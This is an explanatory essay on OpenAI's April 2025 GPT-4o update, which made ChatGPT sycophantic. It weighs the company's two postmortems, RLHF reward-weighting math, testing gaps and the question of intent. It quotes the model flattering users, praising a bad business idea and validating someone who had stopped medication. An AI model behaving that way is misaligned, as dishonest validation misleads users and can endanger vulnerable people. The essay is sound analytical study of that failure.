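# OpenAI's postmortems on the April 2025 sycophancy update: what they show about intent

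## The April 2025 update and how ChatGPT models are trained and released

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default large language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised them excessively, agreed with almost anything and encouraged unwise plans, behaviour usually called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the version on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and published two explanations of what had gone wrong.

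About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document setting out how its models should behave, included a rule against flattery. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the episode is now of interest mostly for the company's two postmortems, which are reviews written after a failure. They bear on whether anyone meant ChatGPT to behave this way.

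### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that day list changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later conceded that these notes left out too much.

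Complaints reached Altman almost at once. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) recounts that on 25 April an X user told him the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and that he agreed and promised a fix. Over the weekend, screenshots spread on X and Reddit. In one, a Reddit user had asked about a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. Software blogger Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reprinted the reply, in which ChatGPT also admired the proposed product names.

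Other replies were alarming. One message described a person who had stopped taking medication and had left their family because they believed the family was behind radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." When another user wrote of feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT replied, "You're stepping into something very big" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, Fortune).

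The medication message was an example prompt rather than a real patient's message. VentureBeat (2025) attributed it to @AISafetyMemes, an X account critical of AI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) later listed it simply as a reported case of a user making these claims. A staged prompt shows what the model would write in reply to such a message, but it is poor evidence of how often users sent such messages or how the model behaved in ordinary conversation. The early reports of ordinary use are mainly second-hand stories, such as a Reddit user's account of a friend who asked ChatGPT about relationship trouble and was told that every negative thought was correct.

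On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, described this on X as a first fix. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces Altman's Tuesday post, which said that all free users were back on the older version and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day.

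OpenAI published the short postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that Tuesday, 29 April. Willison found it thin, and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published a postmortem at all. The longer one followed on Friday 2 May and described how the company trains, tests and releases its models. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from it. The other main source is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

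### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. Agreeing with a user who is right, or comforting one who is grieving, is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which means going along with a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance.

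The word covers at least three behaviours, and the April complaints mixed them freely.

Flattery is praise beyond what the person has earned. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures it by scoring the praise in a reply, P, and estimating the praise the situation warrants, W, from the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. The excess is max(0, P − W), so a reply with too little praise scores zero. Congratulating a child on solving 5 + 5 may be fine, but congratulating a mathematics professor on it is sycophantic, even in the same words.

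Agreement with false claims is easier to identify because there is a right answer to compare with. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model confirms it, the model has echoed an error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts this as sycophancy only if the model gives the correct answer when asked neutrally, since the error might otherwise come from missing knowledge.

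Validation of harmful plans or emotions is the hardest to measure, since often there is no fact for the model to get wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked an online forum whether this was wrong. The forum said it was, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". On a set of such posts, where human readers had faulted the writer, the eight models tested excused the writer 42% of the time on average. On open-ended requests for advice, the models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of cases, against 22% for human respondents. The higher rate does not by itself prove that the models reassure too much, since people on advice forums may be too brusque, but the comparison with the forum's verdicts is harder to dismiss.

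These distinctions may reflect differences in how models work internally. In a 2025 paper, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that false agreement and praise correspond to different directions in the internal activity of several openly available models. Pushing a model along one direction made that behaviour more common and barely changed the other. They did not study GPT-4o or emotional validation, but their result suggests that a test for one kind of sycophancy can miss another. A model could reject a user's false arithmetic and still congratulate them for abandoning their medication. In its longer postmortem, OpenAI counted fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the April update's faults, alongside flattery.

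### How a ChatGPT model is made

Developers build a model like GPT-4o in stages. In pre-training, they have a neural network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each error. The network learns grammar, facts and styles of argument this way. It does not yet behave like an assistant, and may continue a question with more questions.

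Everything after that is post-training. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI repeats this process on a great many prompts. The training gives the model dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, including to prompts that never appeared in training.

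The score is the reward signal. It can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, but much of what people want from a chatbot is hard to check this way. The common solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to guide the language model. The language model is therefore trained on an estimate of what people would prefer. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model changes too much from its starting point, because otherwise it would always give whichever response scores best.

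OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. It says its considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and the relative weights matter as much as the signals. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A signal that rewards sound advice might give a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while a signal that tracks what users like might give them 0.5 and 0.9.

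| Weight on sound advice | Weight on user liking | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training favours candour with the weights in the upper row and flattery with those in the lower row, though the signals themselves are unchanged and nobody has written an instruction to flatter. The sum is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its real weights or its method of combining scores. But it fits the terms used in the longer postmortem, which distinguishes a "primary reward signal", whose content OpenAI has not disclosed, from an additional signal introduced with the April update. This additional signal, called the "thumbs signal" here, drew on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies.

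By OpenAI's count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching the model in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training rather than training from scratch. Teams often test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. The April update combined several changes, including the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data and a different handling of memory.

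### What the model reads before it answers

A model's reply depends on both its weights and the text it is given. The company writes part of that text, called the system prompt, to set the model's tone and general conduct. Users normally don't see it. Changing it requires no retraining, so OpenAI could alter ChatGPT's behaviour overnight on 27 April. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and instructions alone will not remove it (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI later replaced the whole model.

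ChatGPT's memory adds more text to the model's input. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes two forms of memory. Saved memories hold details such as a user's job or taste in formatting, while chat history draws on past conversations. Chat history arrived on 10 April 2025, two weeks before the April update. Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), which relies on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, explains that ChatGPT keeps a running summary of the user's earlier chats and inserts it at the start of each new one, without changing the model's weights.

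Memory quite possibly made the flattery worse for some people. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In April 2025, only paying subscribers had the form of memory that draws on chat history, so that form cannot explain what free users saw.

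### How OpenAI decides what to release

A finished candidate then goes through several kinds of test. Offline evaluations run the model on a fixed set of prompts and score the answers before any user sees them. OpenAI uses them to test areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. They are easy to repeat and allow clean comparisons between versions, but they can only detect faults that someone thought to write prompts for. Safety evaluations can block a launch. In early 2025 they focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.

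Expert testing is looser. OpenAI staff talk to the model and judge whether its manner seems right, which the company calls a "vibe check".

In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the new model while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side responses people prefer, and patterns of use. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an A/B test shows what people do with a model in real life, but it doesn't show why. Someone may come back because the answers were useful or because they were pleasant to hear, and the figure for returning users doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

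Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, for the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those versions, the standout was one known inside the company as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update. The two accounts differ slightly on the order of testing. OpenAI lists expert testing before A/B tests, while the reporters put the vibe check after users had already preferred HH in those tests.

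### Three facts that are easy to run together

Whether OpenAI "intended" the sycophancy of April 2025 involves three separate questions, each with its own evidence: whether the behaviour came from training, whether the company selected it, and how it got through review. Training might produce a flattering model that the company then discards. A company might choose a model because users like it, without knowing that they like the flattery. Reviewers might notice the flattery and approve the model anyway, or never look for it. Three readings of the episode differ in which of these they emphasise.

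One reading of the update is that training produced a disposition nobody at OpenAI intended. Another is that OpenAI chose the behaviour by choosing the metrics it used to train and select its models. A third is that the review process failed to stop the kind of model it existed to stop.

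## What the two postmortems claim and how firmly

OpenAI gives a single cause in its short 29 April postmortem. In the 2 May postmortem, it lists several causes and hedges nearly all of them.

In both postmortems, OpenAI calls the behaviour unintended, but only in passing. On 29 April it wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects", a remark about personality design in general. On 2 May it wrote of validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". The same sentence begins "It aimed to please the user", where "it" could be the model or the update. On a strict reading, OpenAI denied intending these ways of pleasing users but did not quite deny that pleasing them was a goal. It probably meant that nobody wanted any of this behaviour.

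OpenAI offered no evidence for either version, such as a record of what the team had set out to do. The closest was a line in the first postmortem about making the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". The case for an accident therefore rests on OpenAI's account of the causes.

### The causal claims and their hedges

The first row below comes from the short postmortem and the others from the longer one.

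| What OpenAI claimed | How firmly | Support it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Too much focus on short-term feedback skewed the model towards disingenuous support | Stated as fact | None |
| Changes to user feedback, memory, fresher data and other things tipped the model into sycophancy when combined | "Early assessment"; each "may have played a part" | Each change had looked beneficial alone; no figures |
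| Together the changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" | None |
| The primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check | Stated as background fact | None |
| User feedback favours more agreeable responses | "Can sometimes" | None |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" | Follows from the previous claim |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | "In some cases", with no evidence of a broad increase | Unspecified observations |

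By 2 May OpenAI had dropped the confident claim in the top row, which blamed a short-term focus, and was blaming a combination of changes. The two diagnoses are compatible, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are short-term feedback, given on the spot to a single reply. OpenAI also returned to the older wording that August in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Still, it is odd that OpenAI made its firmest claim first, when it had had the least time to investigate.

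The other unhedged claim sits in a subordinate clause. OpenAI "believes" that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, but it takes for granted that this signal "had been holding sycophancy in check". By its own account, it had no deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy. Its research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance may have produced some measurements, but OpenAI cited none. The claim matters because it makes the episode the failure of a working safeguard. Without it, the April update could equally have sharply worsened an existing fault.

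The one piece of support in the table is weaker than it looks. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, which suggests that combining them caused the problem. But the thumbs signal would probably have looked beneficial alone even if it had caused nearly all of the flattery, because people often like agreeable replies and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Good individual results would therefore be expected whether the changes were harmful only together or one of them was harmful from the start.

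OpenAI was much firmer about its review process than about why the model became sycophantic. It said without qualification that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch the behaviour, and that launching was "the wrong call". A reasonable explanation is that a company can look up what it tested and who objected, but has to run experiments to learn why a trained network behaves as it does. OpenAI published the longer postmortem four days after starting the rollback, which left little time for experiments, so it was right to hedge about the cause.

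OpenAI's hedges tended to disappear in other people's accounts. Georgetown Law quoted the sentence about the weakened reward signal but left out "we believe", and put it under a heading that said OpenAI had applied heavier weights to user satisfaction. OpenAI said that it added a signal, and has never published a weight. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, was more careful and noted that the company did not blame the thumbs data outright.

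Neither postmortem lists the system prompt as a possible cause of the sycophancy; both mention it only as part of the fix. But Aidan McLaughlin, the OpenAI model designer who announced the first fix, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law records. Willison suspected that the fix had included deleting the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied it. The prompt is unlikely to have been the whole problem, since OpenAI later replaced the model. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, OpenAI also says that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. But if McLaughlin was right, OpenAI's published list of causes left out a message that its employees had written in plain English.

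### What OpenAI said about memory

OpenAI listed better use of memory among the combined changes, any of which may have played a part in the sycophancy. It added that it had seen users' memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, "although we don’t have evidence that it broadly increases it". Some summaries went further and presented memory as a confirmed cause. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the memory feature "made the effect even stronger", and OpenAI said it had worked out what went wrong.

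These two statements may be about different things. The item on the list is a change OpenAI made in building the update, perhaps training the model to make more use of remembered details, though the company did not explain. The later sentence is about how a particular user's memories affect the model's responses, and it could apply to any version. Someone whose stored memories describe a misunderstood genius might get much more flattery than someone whose memories contain only a job title and a preference for short answers. Such an effect could be serious for a few people but barely change the average. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had looked for a broad effect and found none, or had not yet looked.

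OpenAI did not rule out memory as a cause either. Willison, who already distrusted the memory feature, was about right that it might be part of the explanation but was "not definitively the cause".

A more damaging story about memory was circulating at the same time. *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, by Goedecke, quoted a post by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. Parakhin recalled that "when we were first shipping Memory" the plan had been to let people see the profiles the system kept of them. He said people took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden, and "hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). If that described OpenAI, the flattery would have been a deliberate way to avoid offending users, and the claim that it was "not intended" would be false. Goedecke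 found the post a shockingly frank disclosure from an insider. But it is poor evidence about the April update, because Parakhin had been an executive at Microsoft rather than OpenAI, the post does not make clear whose training it refers to, and OpenAI has published nothing that matches it.

### Was the thumbs signal new?

The two postmortems are hardest to reconcile on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the first, OpenAI presented them as a routine part of training, saying that it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". The natural reading is that OpenAI had overdone an established practice. In the second, OpenAI wrote that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on those clicks, which sounds like a new part of training.

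Early readers believed the second version. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the clicks had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Goedecke went further and concluded that OpenAI had not previously used them "at all for RL" (reinforcement learning). OpenAI did not say that, and the additional signal could have been added to an older one that used the same clicks differently.

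Both statements can be true. OpenAI might already have used the clicks to choose good replies for the model to imitate during supervised fine-tuning, or mixed them with other data when training a reward model. In April it could then have turned them into a separate score for the first time. This explanation fits the wording best, because "teach" in the first document covers almost any use of the data, while "introduced" and "additional" are fairly exact words in a document written to explain the training. Possibly, though, someone writing in a hurry on 29 April described a new practice as an established one.

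Later remarks by OpenAI staff do not settle the matter. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released that July, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that OpenAI trains its models to favour the kind of reply that earns more thumbs-up clicks, and that this can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". His description again makes training on thumbs sound like ordinary practice, but he was explaining the general method to a lay audience and did not say when OpenAI had adopted it. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback, which would be true on either version.

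The answer matters for judging intent. If OpenAI had trained on the clicks for years without a comparable uproar, the important change in April was probably the weight OpenAI gave them, which somebody chose. Earlier versions of GPT-4o would also have learned partly from users' approval. If the clicks were new to reinforcement learning, the update looks more like an experiment with an unfamiliar signal. That would make OpenAI's surprise more believable, but its failure to test for the most obvious side effect harder to excuse.

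### What OpenAI has not disclosed

An outside researcher could not check OpenAI's explanation from what the company has published. The main gaps are these:

- **The weights of the reward signals**, before and after the update. These would show how far the balance moved and whether the thumbs signal was a minor addition or a major one.
- **The full list of changes.** OpenAI named user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and did not say what the others were.
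- **Evaluation scores.** OpenAI said the offline results "generally looked good", without numbers and without saying which ones did not.
- **A/B test results.** It has not said how many people tried the model, for how long, or by what margin they preferred it.
- **Tests with one change removed at a time**, which researchers call ablations. OpenAI could retrain the model without the thumbs signal, leave everything else as it was, and measure the flattery again, then do the same for memory and for the fresher data. This is the most direct way to find out which changes mattered. OpenAI has not said whether it ran any.
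- **Names.** The author of the longer postmortem is given as "OpenAI", and the launch decision belongs to "we".

In a Georgetown Law brief from July 2025, four former technology officials at US consumer protection and antitrust agencies asked for several of these things. They also asked what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before 25 April, what internal reports existed, who authorised the release, and whether the company had told users that some of their conversations raised safety concerns. They observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

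OpenAI called its assessment "early" and said it was still working to understand what had happened. It does not appear to have published a final assessment since, though one may exist inside the company. In the August post on what it optimises for, OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" but did not explain how.

The *GPT-5 System Card*, from the same month, comes closest to a follow-up. In it, OpenAI describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Within about three months, OpenAI had the kind of measurement it had lacked in April. It gave no score for the withdrawn April update or the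 version before it, so the results don't show how much worse the update made things. On the cause, OpenAI wrote only of sycophantic behaviours "that emerged in our GPT-4o model". It dropped the earlier, hedged list of contributing changes and did not attribute the behaviours to anyone's actions.

### Reasons to trust and distrust the account

OpenAI had obvious reasons to prefer the word "unintended". Admitting that it had set out to flatter its users would have damaged trust in the company and perhaps brought lawsuits. Blaming a bad interaction between several sensible changes is also convenient for a company, because no single change, team or person is at fault. The explanation may still be true, but OpenAI's saying so adds little to whatever other evidence there is.

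Other statements are more credible because they make OpenAI look bad and it had no obvious reason to invent them. OpenAI admitted that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", that it had no launch test specifically for this behaviour even though its Model Spec discourages it, and that it released the update although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The New York Times's interviews with employees also support OpenAI's general account of the testing.

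That credibility does not extend to the denial of intent, because the admissions are all about carelessness, and a company accused of manipulating its users might be quite willing to admit to carelessness instead. The admissions are good evidence of the carelessness itself. They fit an accident well, but they would also fit a company that wanted a more pleasing model, got one, and did not look closely at how it pleased users.

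The omission of a problem from a postmortem doesn't show that the company was unaware of it. OpenAI's first postmortem, published on 29 April, didn't mention the expert testers' doubts. OpenAI must have known of them, since by its own account it had weighed them before launch. A reader who had only the first postmortem might well have concluded that nobody had noticed anything.

OpenAI's account also seems to have become more favourable to the company over time. In the longer postmortem, published on 2 May, the company called the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and said it was clear within two days of the rollout that the model's behaviour fell short. In the July podcast, Chen said that only "a small fraction of our power users" had flagged the problem and that most ordinary users had not noticed it. OpenAI published no figures with the episode. Both descriptions could be accurate, since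 people looking for a change may notice it when others don't. Where OpenAI's statements differ, the 2 May postmortem is usually the better evidence because it is the most detailed and the least flattering to the company.

### First reactions to the documents

Many people were not satisfied with the first postmortem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* collected some of the complaints. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people had noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". By that argument, a more skilful flatterer would have drawn no complaints and so no postmortem. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix.

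The second postmortem got a much better reception. Willison, who had called the first "relatively thin", was delighted with it and compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model by hand. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem".

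Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had led its testing for dangerous capabilities, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy evaluations before launch. OpenAI's wording was slightly narrower, saying that it had no "specific deployment evaluations" for sycophancy. Adler hoped OpenAI would now write tests for every goal in the Model Spec. In a later essay, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he called the missing tests "only part of the story" and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

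Ryan Lowe said more about the training. Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* introduces him as one of the creators of InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences. Lowe had been criticising OpenAI over the update, but said he was glad it had published the details. The thumbs signal caught his attention, and he too took it to be new. OpenAI had written that the signal was "often useful", but Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody yet understood all the ways it could go wrong.

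## The case that training produced a disposition nobody intended

On this reading, ChatGPT's flattery, including its praise for terrible business ideas, was an unintended by-product of training. Nobody at OpenAI told the model to flatter users, and the company's published rules forbade it. Each change in the April update had looked like an improvement when engineers tested it separately, but together the changes rewarded flattery during training.

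Part of this case rests on what OpenAI had written down before the update. The larger part rests on how reinforcement learning works.

### The rule against flattery

The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated 11 April, thirteen days before the rollout began, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It tells the model to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise" when users want criticism of their work. In one of its examples, a reply violates this rule by praising a haiku without mentioning that it breaks the usual syllable pattern. The preceding section, on honesty, rules out white lies, such as assuring a man who cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him.

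The April replies were far worse than either example. OpenAI was therefore breaking its own detailed rule, which it says its training takes into account.

The Model Spec's rule against flattery is decent evidence that the people who wrote it did not want this behaviour. If they had secretly wanted a flattering product, they would have had little reason to spell out in public what flattery looks like and give critics a standard to quote. The rule is weaker evidence about the people who tuned the rewards or chose which model to release, who may have been different people. A company can also publish a rule without enforcing it, and the Model Spec does not show how much weight training gave to this one.

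### How a reward spreads a behaviour

The case also needs a mechanism for how training can produce flattery that nobody requested. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked one out for an idealised version of training.

Before reinforcement learning, a model gives each possible reply y to a prompt some probability, π_base(y). Let r(y) be the reward. When training has struck the best balance between earning reward and staying near the starting model, the new probabilities are

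π_β(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)).

The number β measures how strongly training favors reward. At β = 0, training leaves the model unchanged. Because of the exponential, a fixed lead in reward over a rival reply multiplies a reply's odds against that rival by a fixed factor. At β = 10, a lead of 0.1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 by about 148.

Now let g(y) be 1 if a reply is flattering and 0 if it isn't. The average of g is then the share of replies that flatter:

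E_β[g] = Σ g(y) π_base(y) exp(β r(y)) / Σ π_base(y) exp(β r(y)).

Differentiating this fraction with respect to β gives E_β[g r] − E_β[g] E_β[r], which is the definition of a covariance. So

dE_β[g]/dβ = Cov_β(g, r).

Optimizing harder for a reward makes flattery more common whenever flattering replies score higher than the model's current replies do on average. This can happen without an explicit reward for flattery. Rewarding user satisfaction is enough if flattered users tend to be satisfied.

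OpenAI says it used several reward signals. Suppose there are two, a primary signal p and a thumbs signal t, and that the thumbs signal has weight w:

r = (1 − w) p + w t.

Covariances add in the same proportions, which gives

Cov(g, r) = (1 − w) Cov(g, p) + w Cov(g, t).

If the primary signal penalizes flattery, its covariance with flattery is negative, −a. If the thumbs signal rewards flattery, its covariance is positive, b. The total covariance is positive when w, the weight on the thumbs signal, is greater than a/(a + b). Training increases flattery above that weight and reduces it below. Shapira and colleagues analyse a single fixed reward and do not split it, but the split requires only that covariances add.

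OpenAI believes its changes weakened a primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In the formula, this has a fairly exact meaning: either w went up or a went down, which tipped the balance toward sycophancy.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented scores, a user shows the model a poor plan, and the model can reply candidly or with flattery. The primary reward signal gives the candid reply 1 and the flattering reply 0. The signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives the candid reply 0.2 and the flattering reply 0.9.

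With weight w on the thumbs signal, the candid reply scores (1 − w) + 0.2w, or 1 − 0.8w, and the flattering one scores 0.9w. The difference is 1.7w − 1, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 1/1.7, or about 0.59. If the model initially gives the two replies equally often and β is 10, the flattering reply's share after training is 1/(1 + exp(−10(1.7w − 1))).

| Weight on thumbs signal | Flattery's lead in reward | Share of flattering replies |
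|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.49 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 18% |
| 0.6 | +0.02 | 55% |
| 0.8 | +0.36 | 97% |

The lead in the middle column grows linearly with the weight, but the flattery doesn't. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 has almost no visible effect, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 triples the flattery. An engineer who had raised the weight in small steps and seen little change each time would have had some reason to expect little from the next step.

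The result also depends on the starting point. If the model had begun by flattering in 1% of replies instead of 50%, a weight of 0.8 would have raised flattery to only 27%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the shift shrinks towards zero as the starting model becomes nearly certain to reply one way. In their idealised setting, training amplifies an existing tendency and cannot create a new one.

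### Two changes that are harmless apart

OpenAI's explanation involves a combination of changes, so the example needs a second one. In the example, the first change is the new thumbs signal, with a weight of 0.4. The second weakens the primary signal, so that the candid reply's advantage on it falls from 1 to 0.4. Fresher training data might do this by adding kinds of conversation on which the primary signal is unreliable, but that is a guess, and OpenAI has not described such an effect.

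| Changes made | Flattery's lead in reward | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.00 | Under 0.01% |
| Thumbs signal only | −0.32 | 3.9% |
| Duller primary signal only | −0.40 | 1.8% |
| Both | +0.04 | 60% |

Someone who had tested the changes separately might have added the two small effects and expected about 6% flattery, but the combined model flatters ten times as often. Undoing either change would fix the problem, so neither can be singled out as the cause. This case best supports the reading that nobody intended the disposition, because each team's work passes its own test and the problem appears only when the changes are combined.

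The same formula is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the thumbs signal alone caused the flattery. With the primary signal unchanged and a weight of 0.7 on the thumbs signal, flattery still reaches 87%. Ablations would distinguish the two explanations, because removing either change would eliminate the flattery under the first, but only removing the thumbs signal would do so under the second.

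A short training run can also mislead about what longer training will do. Suppose candid replies always score 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 5. Flattering replies average only 0.5, so weak training (β = 0.2) reduces their share slightly, from 50% to 49%. At β = 1, the rare high scores outweigh the many zeros and the share rises to 85%. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which mild pressure increases the bad behaviour and strong pressure removes it. Either way, a team that checked for flattery early in training could have drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate measurement.

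### Where an agreeable reward comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace a reward model's preference for agreement to the people who supply the ratings. They define sycophancy narrowly, as the average probability that a model endorses the user's view on prompts where that view is false. For pairs of replies to such prompts, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the mistake, they average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the average is positive, a reward model that captures the raters' preferences exactly will score agreement above correction on average, and lightly training a language model to increase that score will make it more sycophantic.

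Even if most raters usually prefer agreement, the learned reward can favour correction, because a few cases of intense dislike can outweigh a lot of mild approval. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 70% of the time in 90% of the pairs, but only once in 10,000 times in the other 10%. It still wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at about −0.16, so the learned reward favours correction.

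The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them all with three publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

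They next tested whether this predicts behaviour. They had a language model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, best-of-N sampling, selects more strongly for high reward as N grows. Sycophancy rose with N where the reward model favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

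These results support the mechanism, but the experiments differed considerably from ChatGPT. The reward models were small, the questions had right answers, and the researchers used different written instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The reward also favoured correction on most prompts. An ordinary reward model does seem to give sycophantic replies lower scores much of the time, which makes OpenAI's claim about its primary signal more plausible.

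One of the paper's conjectures closely fits the April update. People may prefer a reply that agrees with them because they share its mistake, and this effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Hired raters usually judge replies to other people's prompts, while someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is nearly always judging a reply to their own. The researchers did not test the conjecture, but if it is right, the thumbs signal came from raters who were among the most likely to reward replies that repeated their mistakes.

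### Whether users reward agreement

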